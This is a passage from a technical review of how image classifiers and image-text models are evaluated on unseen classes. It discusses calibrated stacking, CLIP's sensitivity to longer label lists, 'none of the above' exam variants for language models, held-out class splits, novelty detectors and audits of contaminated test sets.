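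The length of the list cannot explain the collapse in accuracy on unseen animals, because the classifier chose among the same fifty names for seen animals, and its accuracy on those fell by at most one point. Chao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a bias in the scores. Training teaches the scoring function for "badger" to give high scores to badgers and low scores to the other seen animals. The training data includes no raccoon dogs as examples of non-badgers, so the function isn't trained to give them low scores. Seen classes therefore tend to score higher than unseen classes, even on images of unseen classes.

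Another experiment by Chao and colleagues supports this account. When they trained ordinary classifiers on labelled images of both groups of classes, simply taking the highest score gave a good balance between the two groups. The imbalance appeared when one group had no labelled examples.

The drop was smaller on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, 50 of them unseen. The accuracy of the structured version of SynC fell from 54.4% to 13.2% on unseen species and from 73.0% to 72.0% on seen species.

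### Calibrated stacking

The remedy that Chao and colleagues propose, *calibrated stacking*, is the rule behind the seen-unseen curve described earlier. If f_c(x) is the score of class c for input x and γ is the constant subtracted from seen classes, the system returns the class with the largest value of

f_c(x) − γ × [c is a seen class]

where the bracket equals 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. Suppose a photograph of a raccoon dog scores 0.62 for "badger", 0.58 for "fox" and 0.55 for "raccoon dog". Without a correction, the system answers "badger". With γ = 0.1, the three values become 0.52, 0.48 and 0.55, and the system answers "raccoon dog". The same correction can spoil a right answer. A badger that scores 0.60 for "badger" and 0.55 for "raccoon dog" drops to 0.50 for the correct name, and the system now calls it a raccoon dog.

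The rule amounts to a detector of unseen classes, since it chooses an unseen name whenever the best unseen score minus the best seen score is greater than −γ. Chao and colleagues compared it with two dedicated novelty detectors, which first decide whether an image looks unlike the seen classes and then choose a name from only the seen or only the unseen classes. With the structured version of SynC on AwA, calibrated stacking had an area under the seen-unseen curve of 0.583, compared with 0.424 and 0.373 for the two detectors. On CUB, the areas were 0.356 for calibrated stacking and 0.199 and 0.224 for the detectors. Chao and colleagues suggest that the detectors did worse because they model all the seen classes as a single class and lose the differences between them.

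A working system needs one value of γ, and its developers must choose it without looking at the unseen classes in the test. Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018), in *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, choose it using only the training data. They set aside some seen classes as stand-ins for unseen ones and hold back a fifth of the images from the remaining classes. They train on the rest, try different values of γ and keep the one with the highest harmonic mean of the two accuracies. Then they retrain with the set-aside classes and images included and use that γ in the test.

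Averaged over eight methods, the harmonic mean rose from 28.5 to 42.2 on CUB and from 28.2 to 57.1 on AwA2, a later version of AwA with new images. Calibration does not account for the whole gain, because Le Cacheux and colleagues also retuned the strength of regularization, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Neither change required labelled images of unseen classes. Much of the apparent inability to recognize new classes came from a mismatch between the scores for seen and unseen classes.

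Calibration cannot make up for uninformative scores. Chao and colleagues tested three methods on ImageNet with 1,509 unseen classes, all closely related to the seen ones, and each method's area under the curve was only about 0.04. In a smaller ImageNet test with 1,000 unseen classes, they replaced the vector for each class name with the average of image features from that class. The area rose from 0.04 to 0.25, compared with 0.35 for classifiers trained on labelled images of every class. Most of the gap between 0.04 and 0.35 therefore came from poor descriptions of the classes.

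### A larger comparison, and the case for the longer list

Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, repeated the experiment with more methods, using the same data and rules for each. They also drew up new lists of unseen classes, because some classes on the usual lists had appeared in the images used to pretrain the feature extractor. Every method lost accuracy on unseen classes when the seen classes were added to the allowed answers, but the size of the loss varied considerably.

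*Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), the shorter conference version, reports how accuracy on unseen classes fell when seen classes were added to the list of allowed answers. ALE, which learns how well images and attribute lists fit together, fell from 59.9% to 16.8% on AwA and from 54.9% to 23.7% on CUB. DAP, which predicts each attribute separately, fell from 44.1% to zero on AwA, while naming 88.7% of the seen animals correctly. The best method on CUB also changed. SynC led with 55.6% when the list held only unseen species, ahead of ALE and of DeViSE, which had 52.0%. On the full list, DeViSE led with 23.8%, while ALE had 23.7% and SynC 11.5%.

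Xian and colleagues argue for the longer list because, in practice, nobody knows beforehand whether the next image belongs to a seen or an unseen class, so nobody can choose the right short list for the classifier. They conclude that accuracy on seen classes matters as much as accuracy on unseen ones, and they rank the methods by the harmonic mean of the two.

This is a good reason to report results on the full list, but it doesn't make the ranking reliable. Apart from one variant with a novelty detector, Xian and colleagues compared the methods without correcting for the bias towards seen names. A method could lose only because its scores for seen and unseen names were badly aligned, which developers can easily fix afterwards. When Le Cacheux and colleagues applied their correction to every method, a plain linear model came close to the best published results and sometimes beat them. To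 compare methods fairly on the full list, researchers therefore need to calibrate each one first, using the same procedure.

Xian and colleagues also found that published results had used lists of different lengths. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs, the standard test has 72 unseen classes, but two earlier papers had reported results on 10. For one of those methods, SSE, accuracy was 74.5% with 10 classes and 54.5% with 72. The shorter test also contains images from fewer classes, so the 20-point difference does not measure the effect of the list alone.

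The number of classes is not a reliable guide to difficulty, because which classes are on the list can matter more. In ImageNet tests, SynC was right 10.75% of the time on the thousand unseen classes with the most images and 3.52% of the time on the thousand with the fewest, which tend to be narrow categories.

### Expanding CLIP's vocabulary

The image-text model CLIP scores each name on the user's list separately, so the rule about longer lists applies to it. Ren and colleagues lengthened the list to test whether CLIP could handle any vocabulary, as its design seems to allow.

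Their main data set, CIFAR100, has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, such as insects, flowers and medium-sized mammals. They first measured accuracy within each group, with only that group's five names allowed, and took the mean. The mean was 68.3% for a version of CLIP built on a network called ResNet-101. They then merged the groups one at a time, in many random orders, and averaged the accuracy over all the steps. This average was 55.4%, which is 12.9 points lower.

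This figure comes from the test that adds images and names together. In the test that adds only names, the same model averaged 54.9%, a fall of 13.4 points. Both results average over lists of every length, so they understate how much accuracy falls with the full list. A stronger version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, scored 81.2% on the insect images with the five insect names and 57.0% with all 100 names.

The size of the fall varied greatly between tests:

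| What Ren and colleagues merged | Change in accuracy when they added images and names |
|---|---|
| Groups within CIFAR100, ResNet-101 version of CLIP | −12.9 points |
| Groups within ImageNet, average over models | −2.7 points |
| Whole general-purpose data sets, average over models | −15.3 points |

The choice of competing names seems to explain these differences better than how much the list grew. The ImageNet lists grew from 20 names to 260 and from 4 to 68, which is proportionally not much less than the growth from 5 to 100 on CIFAR100. CIFAR100 puts foxes and raccoons in one group, wolves and bears in a second and squirrels and rabbits in a third, so each merger can add animals that resemble those already on the list. One of the two ImageNet groupings has broad groups such as birds, garments and wheeled vehicles, and a model is unlikely to mistake a bird for a "trailer truck". Ren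 and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their results within CIFAR100 fit it. Adding the other groups' names lowered ViT-B/32's score by about 21 points on medium-sized mammals and half a point on flowers.

When whole data sets are merged, some class names overlap in meaning, such as "cat" in CIFAR10 and "tiger cat" in ImageNet. If CLIP calls a CIFAR10 picture of a striped cat a tiger cat, the scorer marks it wrong, although the answer may be correct. On the combination of CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, adding names alone lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-101 version by 28.2 points. An unknown part of that loss would disappear if the scorer accepted any correct name.

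A third combination, of flowers, pets and cars, had no such overlap, and adding names changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. When Ren and colleagues also added the images, the accuracy of one model, SLIP, fell from 35.0% to 26.0%. The extra names had changed almost none of its answers, so the nine-point drop must come from the averaging. The starting figure gives each data set equal weight, but the merged figure gives each image equal weight, so a large data set on which the model does badly pulls the merged figure down. Keeping the images fixed avoids this problem.

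CLIP is sensitive to new names because its scores are close together. On CIFAR100, the median gap in cosine similarity between the right name and the best wrong one was 0.005, so a new name that scores only slightly higher than the existing wrong ones can displace the right one. Ren and colleagues searched a dictionary for the most harmful additions and found that three of them, "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae", lowered CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR10 by 52.7 points. No real user would add these names to a list of ten everyday objects, so the result is a bound on how much an unlucky list could lower accuracy.

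Better models lost less. On CIFAR100, adding names alone lowered the score of the ResNet-101 version of CLIP by 13.4 points and that of ViT-B/16, the strongest version tested, by 7.7. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so current image-text models may lose different amounts.

### Taking the right answer off the list

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran six image-text models twice on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In the first pass, the list of allowed answers held all 1,000 class names. In the second, it omitted the image's own class, leaving 999. Every answer in the second pass was therefore wrong, and the experiment tested whether the model's confidence fell enough for a threshold to catch the error.

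In this design, each image serves as its own control, which avoids the camera problem described earlier. The test is also severe, because ImageNet contains many closely similar classes. When "Norfolk terrier" is removed from the list of allowed answers, the classifier can still give a high score to "Norwich terrier".

With the full list, the models named between 62.1% and 78.5% of the images correctly. Miller and colleagues then set a threshold that kept 95% of those correct answers, and pooled the kept answers with the second-pass answers that also met the threshold. Only about 46% to 58% of the pool was correct, depending on the model. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the pool correct kept no more than about 11% of the correct answers.

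Miller and colleagues found that lengthening the list of names made both naming and rejection worse, which agrees with the experiments on CLIP's vocabulary. Listing every conceivable name to make sure the right one is included therefore does not solve the problem. The user has to accept some risk of omitting the right name or some extra confusion among the names included.

### Scoring ImageNet models on 200 classes

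Evaluators commonly shorten the list of allowed answers when they test image classifiers on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because an earlier classifier mislabeled them, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects. Each covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Evaluators take a model trained on all 1,000, ignore its scores for the 800 classes the dataset leaves out, and count the highest-scoring of the remaining 200 as its answer.

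Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who built both collections, explain in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) that they chose the 200 ImageNet-A classes so that any confusion among them would be a glaring mistake. Mistaking a cat for a candle is stronger evidence of a model's faults than mistaking one breed of terrier for another. This reasoning supports using the test to measure serious errors. It gives less support for using the score to predict how a model will perform in use, because a model with 1,000 outputs will choose among all of them unless its users also shorten the list.

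Shortening the list can raise a model's score on these images but cannot lower it, by the rule given at the start. It also changes the baseline for comparison. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gets 63.9% of ImageNet-R wrong. It gets 7.9% wrong on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, a gap of 56 points. Its error on the whole of ImageNet is about 24%, and using that as the baseline would make the gap 40 points. The 7.9% baseline is better for measuring the effect of unusual images because it covers the same classes. However, the drop from 24% to 7.9% reflects two changes, because the smaller test removes the photographs of the other 800 classes as well as their names.

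ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, has 313 classes, but only 113 correspond to classes in ImageNet. Evaluators of ImageNet classifiers therefore leave out images of the other 200, which the classifiers were not trained on. They may also shorten the list of allowed answers. A score on ObjectNet is hard to interpret unless its report states which classes the evaluators left out and whether they shortened the list.

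### "None of the above" in tests of language models

In multiple-choice exams for language models, the candidate label set is the four or five answer options. Several researchers have replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then becomes the correct answer. The number of options stays the same, so random guessing earns the same score.

*None of the Others* (Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) did this with MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions on many subjects, and with a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. Models lost an average of 57% of their score on MMLU and 50% on the entrance questions, with individual models losing between 10% and 93%. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most accurate model on the original questions but did not lose the least.

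Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same change to medical exam questions. A clinician kept the 68 questions in which the new option made sense. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and by 38.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such training. Each question is worth about 1.5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

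Both papers take the losses as a sign that models rely on recognizing familiar answers. That is plausible, since a model that can work out the answer should be able to detect when it is missing. But the results are harder to interpret than those of the equivalent image experiment. An image classifier scores a picture the same way whichever names are allowed, whereas a language model receives the options as part of the question, so changing an option changes the input. The new task is also harder. To choose "none of the other answers", a model has to reject every alternative, while the original question only required it to find one option better than the rest. A model might also have the medical knowledge but tend to avoid that phrase.

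Another weakness is that "none of the other answers" is correct in every altered question, so a program that always chose it would score 100%. Adding questions where the phrase appears but is wrong would expose such a program, and would also measure how often a model rejects a listed correct answer. The models in these two studies are from early 2025 or earlier, and stronger reasoning models may lose less accuracy.

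### How often the extra labels would matter

An experiment that changes only the list of allowed answers measures how much accuracy falls on a particular set of inputs, but not how often such inputs occur. On AwA, SynC's accuracy on unseen animals fell by 73 points when the list also included the seen animals. If one photograph in a hundred shows an unseen animal, that fall lowers overall accuracy by 0.7 points. If half of them do, it lowers overall accuracy by 36.5 points.

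The results of Miller and colleagues depend on the mix in the same way. Every image in their test appears twice, once with its right name on the list and once without. Their best model on this measure, LanguageBind, accepted about 53% of the images whose name was missing when its threshold kept 95% of its correct answers. When those answers were pooled with the accepted correct ones, 58% of the pool was correct. If the right name were missing for only one image in ten, the same model at the same threshold would accept about 671 correct answers per 1,000 images and 53 answers to images whose name was missing. About 93% of that pool would be correct, though counting ordinary confusions between listed names would lower the figure somewhat.

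As with the bird app, whether the loss matters depends on which list the finished product uses. CLIP's 24-point drop on CIFAR100's insects matters for a general photo search, but not for a museum camera that only photographs a case of those five insects.

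## Experiments that hold classes out of training

Researchers can test a classifier that has already been trained by changing its list of allowed answers. To find out how a classifier responds to classes it never learned, they usually divide the classes in a labelled data set into two groups, train the classifier on images from one group and test it on new images from both. With fourteen kinds of animal, for example, they might train on ten and save the other four for the test.

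Holding classes out of training lets the researcher know the true class of every test image, including those from unseen classes. When all the images come from one collection, a detector can't separate seen from unseen classes by the make of camera. But the score depends on which classes the researcher holds out. If the ten seen classes are woodland mammals, four kinds of lorry are probably easier to reject than wolves, polecats, pine martens and raccoon dogs.

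### From small random splits to ImageNet

Walter Scheirer and others formalized the problem of open-set recognition in 2013. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) lists the small tests that later became standard. In three of them, researchers use a data set with ten classes (handwritten digits, house numbers or everyday objects), train on six and hold out four. In two more, they train on four everyday classes, such as aeroplanes and ships, and use 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR100 as the unseen ones. In the hardest, they train on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and hold out the other 180. They usually average the results over five splits.

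These tests don't control how closely the unseen classes resemble the seen ones. Vaze and colleagues point out that if a classifier trained on aeroplanes and ships rejects a bee, nobody can tell whether it responded to a new kind of object or to some low-level difference between the pictures.

In 2022, Palechor and colleagues built three larger tests using ImageNet photographs and WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. Besides the classes to be recognized and the classes held out of training, each test has a third group of classes used as counter-examples in training.

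| Split | Seen classes | Counter-example classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 things that are not animals |
| Hunting dogs | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 31 other kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| Mixed | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same broad groups | 164 from the same broad groups |

In the dog split, the seen classes are hard to tell apart, but the unseen ones look nothing like them. In the mixed split, the seen classes differ more from each other, and many unseen classes have a close relative among the seen ones. The hunting-dog split falls in between, because its unseen animals are not dogs but share features such as fur with them. Every class has 50 test images.

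### How detectors score an image

A detector needs a number that tends to be higher for seen classes than for unseen ones. The simplest is the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability of the top-scoring class. As explained earlier, softmax discards the overall level of the scores, and two other measures keep it. The *maximum logit* is the highest score before softmax. The *energy score* is the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

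energy score = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose one photograph scores 2 for "badger" and 0 for each of nine other species, while another scores 12 for "badger" and 10 for each of the others. Both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.45, but their maximum logits are 2 and 12, and their energy scores are 2.8 and 12.8. The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most the log of the number of classes, so the two often rank images similarly.

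Other detectors use *features*, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before it computes class scores. Similar images tend to have similar features. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the new image's features to those of the closest training images. A Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the centre of each seen class, adjusts for how much the features normally vary, and takes the smallest result. If badgers vary a lot in one feature and hardly at all in another, a difference in the second feature counts for more than an equal difference in the first. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax also uses the distance from each class's average features. It fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances among the training images and uses that distribution to estimate an extra score for "unknown".

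With image-text models, the negative labels described earlier can also serve as a simple detector that rejects an image if it matches a negative label better than it matches any real class name.

### Fifteen combinations on three splits

Bisgin and colleagues used the three ImageNet splits to compare 15 combinations of training and scoring methods. They trained one ResNet-50 on only the seen classes and another with an extra "garbage" class learned from the counter-examples. They trained a third with the *entropic open-set loss*, which trains the network to give every seen class the same probability when it receives a counter-example. They combined each version with five ways of scoring images, including the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and OpenMax.

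The table shows results for the simplest combination (ordinary training with the maximum softmax probability) and the best result among all 15 combinations. The last two rows give the correct classification rate when the threshold accepts 10% of images from unseen classes.

| | Dogs | Hunting dogs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy, plainest combination | 67.8% | 68.3% | 77.7% |
| AUROC, plainest combination | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
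| Correct classification rate, plainest combination | 55.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| Correct classification rate, best of 15 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 57.4% |

The extra methods added about 14 points on the dog split but only 3 on the mixed split, and both gains are overstated because they come from picking the best of 15 results on the test images. On the dog split, the best combination had a closed-set accuracy of 70.1%, which fell by only 1.4 points when it rejected nine tenths of the unseen images. On the mixed split, the best combination's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 57.4%. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods offered a reasonable improvement over the plain softmax threshold when seen and unseen classes were similar.

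Training on counter-examples helped mainly with the counter-example classes. On the mixed split, with the maximum softmax probability, switching from plain training to the entropic loss raised the correct classification rate from 43.3% to 65.6% when the images to reject came from the counter-example classes, but only from 54.0% to 56.8% when they came from unseen classes. A test that reused the counter-example classes would have shown a gain of about 22 points instead of 3.

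The comparison also includes a case in which AUROC favours the wrong detector. With the entropic loss on the dog split, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.98 and OpenMax 0.95. But at a threshold that accepted 1% of unseen images, the maximum logit system classified 49.6% of the seen images correctly and OpenMax 58.6%. Bisgin and colleagues also report a larger difference at 0.1%. However, with 8,300 unseen images, that threshold depends on only about eight of them.

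Small differences between methods deserve little weight. The hunting-dog split has 1,500 seen-class test images, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points from sampling alone. Four of the 15 combinations had rates between 49.7% and 50.2% on this split, so they are effectively tied.

### Near and far unseen classes

OpenOOD is a set of benchmarks and shared software for testing detectors. It reports results separately for *near* and *far* unseen classes. In the original version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also have an obviously different visual style. For a classifier trained on the everyday objects of CIFAR10, the near sets are CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, which also show specific objects, and the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

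In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the benchmark to ImageNet and tested nearly 40 methods. They found it hard to say which unseen classes are near in meaning to ImageNet's thousand varied training classes, so they grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them and put the difficult sets in the near group. This is a reasonable way to report results for easy and hard tests separately, but lower scores on ImageNet's near group are not evidence that similar classes are harder to reject, because the sets were put in that group for being difficult.

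The 2023 version also fixed two faults in earlier tests. Many researchers had tuned their detectors on the test images, so Zhang and colleagues supplied a set of unseen classes for tuning that does not overlap with the test classes. In the first OpenOOD, some of the unseen test classes also appeared in the extra outlier data used for training, which turned part of the task into ordinary classification. A further test adds images of seen classes in unusual styles, which a good detector should accept. All existing methods struggled with it, so a detector that does well on the standard test may partly be reacting to style.

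No single method in the comparison was best on every data set. Zhang and colleagues count unseen-class images as the positives in FPR@95.

The near-far division is still in common use, and the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) presents it as the usual way to group test sets. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide a better test of whether the division tracks difficulty. Their data set has 3.1 million photographs of small objects in 444 classes, mostly foods. A prototype sorting machine took the photographs as the objects fell freely against a blue background. They trained networks on four classification tasks: 7 classes of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 classes of food.

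The researchers grouped the unseen classes by category, without looking at detectors' results. Near classes are foods outside the task. Far classes are non-food objects such as glass and stones, photographed by the same machine. Extreme images come from ImageNet and three other public collections. A fourth group contains synthetic images that imitate camera failures and corrupted data. The networks classified between 93% and 96% of seen-class objects correctly.

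Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors that work on an already trained network. The table gives results for five of these detectors, averaged over the four tasks and two network designs. GRAM, the best overall, measures how the features in several layers of the network vary together.

| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | AUROC, extreme | Near-class objects accepted when 95% of seen-class objects are |
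|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 36% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 44% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 69% |
| Maximum logit | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Energy | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 60% |

All 22 detectors had a higher AUROC on far classes than on near ones, which supports the division. But ten of the 22 did worse on the extreme images than on near classes. The maximum logit, for example, separated extreme images such as landscape photographs from seen classes less well than it separated other foods, even though a landscape looks very different from a grain of wheat to a person. One possible reason is that a class score measures how strongly the features indicate a class, and strange images can also have strong features. A detector that measures distance from the training data would detect such images.

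These results agree only in part with the earlier comparisons. They support Zhang and colleagues' finding that no method is best everywhere. Several methods that trim or rescale a network's features do well on ImageNet but did poorly on the sorting-machine images. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that their uniform photographs produce more orderly features, which favours detectors that measure distances. They also note that developers often design and validate the trimming methods on ImageNet.

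Bisgin and colleagues' warning about AUROC also holds here. OpenMax had a higher average AUROC (0.91) than another detector, ATS (0.89). But when the threshold was set to accept 99% of objects from seen classes, OpenMax also accepted 71% of objects from unseen classes, while ATS accepted 43%. Krumpl and colleagues argue for this threshold over one that accepts 95% because food-processing companies can seldom afford to throw away 5% of good product.

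Krumpl and colleagues' results do not support the finding that nothing clearly beats the softmax threshold when seen and unseen classes are similar. OpenMax, which both groups tested, accepted 44% of near-class objects at the 95% threshold, while the maximum softmax probability accepted 69%. The finding may therefore be specific to ImageNet photographs or to the mixed split. Krumpl and colleagues tested only detectors that need no retraining, so their results add no evidence about training on counter-examples.

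### Does accuracy on seen classes predict rejection of unseen ones?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on their training classes also tended to be better at noticing new ones. Across the small standard tests and three methods, closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95.

That figure appears to pool tests of very different difficulty, and if so, it overstates the relationship. Every method does well on handwritten digits and badly on TinyImageNet in both accuracy and AUROC, which would produce a high correlation even if accuracy didn't predict which of two models is better at rejection on the same test. Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because every model has the same 1,000 seen classes. Across several network designs, the correlation was 0.88 when the unseen classes resembled the seen ones and 0.63 when they didn't, so in the second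 case accuracy accounts for only about 40% of the variation in AUROC. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, both correlations were at least 0.99.

They also changed the accuracy directly. On TinyImageNet, the baseline AUROC for the maximum softmax probability was 0.58. Longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and a few other standard improvements raised it to 0.83, with no component for detecting new classes. Switching to the maximum logit made little difference there but helped on some of the other tests. They then applied the same improved training to ARPL+CS, a leading specialized method, and its average AUROC over six tests was 0.945, the same as for the maximum logit. Earlier papers often did not report closed-set accuracy, so some of the progress attributed to new methods may have come from better training.

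Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. A more accurate model tends to be better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a more reliable sign that something is wrong. The argument is incomplete, because a model can be well calibrated on the classes it was trained on and still give high confidence to an image from outside them.

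The correlation is also between models on the same test, and it doesn't hold across tests. In Bisgin and colleagues' results, the simplest combination was about ten points more accurate on the mixed split than on the dog split, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.80 against 0.88. High accuracy on easily distinguished classes therefore doesn't show that a classifier will reject new ones.

For image-text models, Miller and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and the ability to reject unlisted classes appeared to hold. They measured rejection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise with accuracy in their test because a more accurate model adds more correct answers to the pool. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and in their figures for the six models it still has a correlation of about 0.87 with accuracy. The relationship did not hold for seven models that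 also locate objects within a picture. One of them, ViLD, was the best at finding and naming objects but the worst at rejecting objects missing from its list of names.

The 2026 results of Krumpl and colleagues show that detecting unseen classes takes more than a good classifier. They tested every detector on the same trained networks, so accuracy on seen classes was the same for all, yet average AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.96. The maximum logit, which had matched the specialized methods in 2021, averaged 0.76, while the maximum softmax probability averaged 0.81. Larger and more complex networks had no clear advantage. Several detectors did work better with ResNet18, the more accurate of the two main designs. This fits the correlation, but two designs are too few to test it.

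### Withholding the name instead of the images

Researchers often can't hold a class out of an image-text model's training, because the model has already learned from a large part of the web. Miller and colleagues therefore call a class unknown if its name is not on the list of names that the user supplies, whatever the model saw in training. Their test, described earlier, removes the name of each image's class from the list.

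The method needs no new photographs, and nobody has to choose which class to hold out because each is left out in turn. It relies on accurate labels, because if an image also shows another listed object, an answer counted as an error may be correct. The test is also narrower than a test of recognizing new things, since it measures only whether a model's similarity scores show that the right name is missing from the list. A model trained on thousands of photographs of Norfolk terriers can still fail it.

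AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.84 with the maximum softmax probability, or its equivalent for one model. For the five models with both measures, raw similarity to the best-matching name gave a lower AUROC, between 0.72 and 0.82. The small image tests showed the opposite, since keeping the overall level of the scores helped there.

Miller and colleagues then added negative labels made of random letters. With 2,500 of them, the model ImageBind gave a real class name to 46% of the images whose own name was missing, down from 100%. But it also matched random strings to some images whose names were on the list, and its accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. If rejecting an image whose name is missing counts as correct, the strings raise overall accuracy only when the right name is missing for more than about 13% of images. With random vectors instead of strings, another model, SigLIP,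 gave a real class name to under 5% of the images whose name was missing, but its accuracy with the full list fell to 21%.

### How much the choice of held-out classes decides the score

The main objection to all these experiments, which the evidence largely supports, is that the researcher can raise or lower the score by choosing different unseen classes.

Vaze and colleagues measured the effect on CUB, the collection of bird photographs. They trained on 100 species and divided the other 100 by how many visual attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, they shared with the training species. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.88 on the dissimilar species and 0.79 on the more similar ones. The specialized method ARPL had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.76. The choice of unseen classes therefore affected AUROC more than the choice of method. The same was true on ImageNet, where changing the classes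 moved AUROC by 0.05 or 0.06 and changing the method moved it by about 0.01.

The number of unseen classes mattered much less. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unseen classes on ImageNet from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by about 0.006. Openness, calculated with the formula of Geng and colleagues, rose from 0.18 to 0.59, so it was a poor guide to the difference in difficulty between the two tests.

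The choice of held-out classes can change the ranking of detectors as well as their scores. With plain training and a threshold that accepted 10% of unseen images, the maximum logit scored 65.6% on the dog split, compared with 55.0% for the maximum softmax probability. On the mixed split, the maximum logit scored 51.9% and the maximum softmax probability 54.0%. A researcher who wanted to promote either score could pick the split that favours it.

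Repeating the experiment with several random splits is the oldest way to keep one lucky split from deciding the result. The spread of results across splits also shows how much the choice of held-out classes matters. However, all the splits come from the same data set, so testing five ways to hold out four of ten digits doesn't show how well a classifier would handle letters.

Grading unseen classes by their similarity to the seen ones gives a range of results instead of one number, but researchers have to decide what similarity means. Palechor and colleagues use position in WordNet and acknowledge that classes close in meaning may not look alike. For ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues add up the WordNet distances from an unseen class to all 1,000 seen classes. This sum can obscure the presence of one very similar seen class. Suppose there are ten seen classes, and one unseen class is at distance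 2 from one of them and 10 from the other nine, for a total of 92. Another is at distance 8 from all ten, for a total of 80. The second class ranks as more similar because its total is lower, even though the first is much closer to one of the seen classes.

Purpose-built data sets can rule out some other explanations for a score. In ICONIC-444, the same machine photographs the seen, near and far classes, and each picture shows a different object. Krumpl and colleagues cleaned the data to keep seen-class objects from appearing among the unseen ones, as they do in several ImageNet test sets. Training from scratch on these images also avoids a problem in Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, where one network had been pretrained on some of the "unseen" classes.

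Someone still has to choose the classes in a larger data set, but the choice can be based on a practical task. A food sorter has to remove glass, stones and other foreign objects, so the far group has a practical meaning that a random draw from ImageNet lacks. The average still depends on which objects the group contains. GRAM accepted about 20% of far-class objects on average at the 95% threshold, but on the almond task with ResNet18 it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. A nut processor worried about splinters from wooden crates would learn more from the figure for wood pellets than from the average.

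## Audits of the test sets

The experiments described so far assume that images counted as unseen belong to classes the system never learned. In an audit, researchers check this by inspecting the images, labels and training data behind a published score, correcting the mistakes they find and recomputing the score. Researchers have found "unseen" images that show a seen class, "unseen" classes that were in the training data, and detectors whose developers tuned them on the test's unseen classes.

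### Seen classes among the unseen images

Suppose a share c of the supposedly unseen images show a seen class. If a detector accepts a share f of the truly unseen images and a share a of the mislabelled ones, then

reported false positive rate = (1 − c) × f + c × a

A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of seen-class images would also accept about 95% of the mislabelled images, if those were typical of their true classes. With half the test images mislabelled, a detector that accepts 10% of truly unseen images would have a reported acceptance rate of 52.5%. A detector that rejects every truly unseen image would still have a reported rate of 47.5%, because it would accept badgers that the test counts as raccoon dogs.

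*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that most of the test sets researchers were using with ImageNet were seriously contaminated with objects from the 1,000 seen classes. In some sets, more than half of the images contained such an object. Krumpl and colleagues describe two ways this happens. A test class can overlap with a seen one, as "hayfield" does with "hay", or a seen object can appear by accident, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

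The auditors drew 400 images from each of 11 test sets and removed those that contained a seen class. Rozumnyi and colleagues later scored the full sets and the cleaned samples with EVA02-L, a large image classifier, using whichever of 21 detectors did best each time. The table shows six of the sets.

| Test set | Images kept, out of 400 | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
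| iNaturalist plants | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Places | 153 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB easy | 151 | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB hard | 208 | 33.1% | 24.0% |

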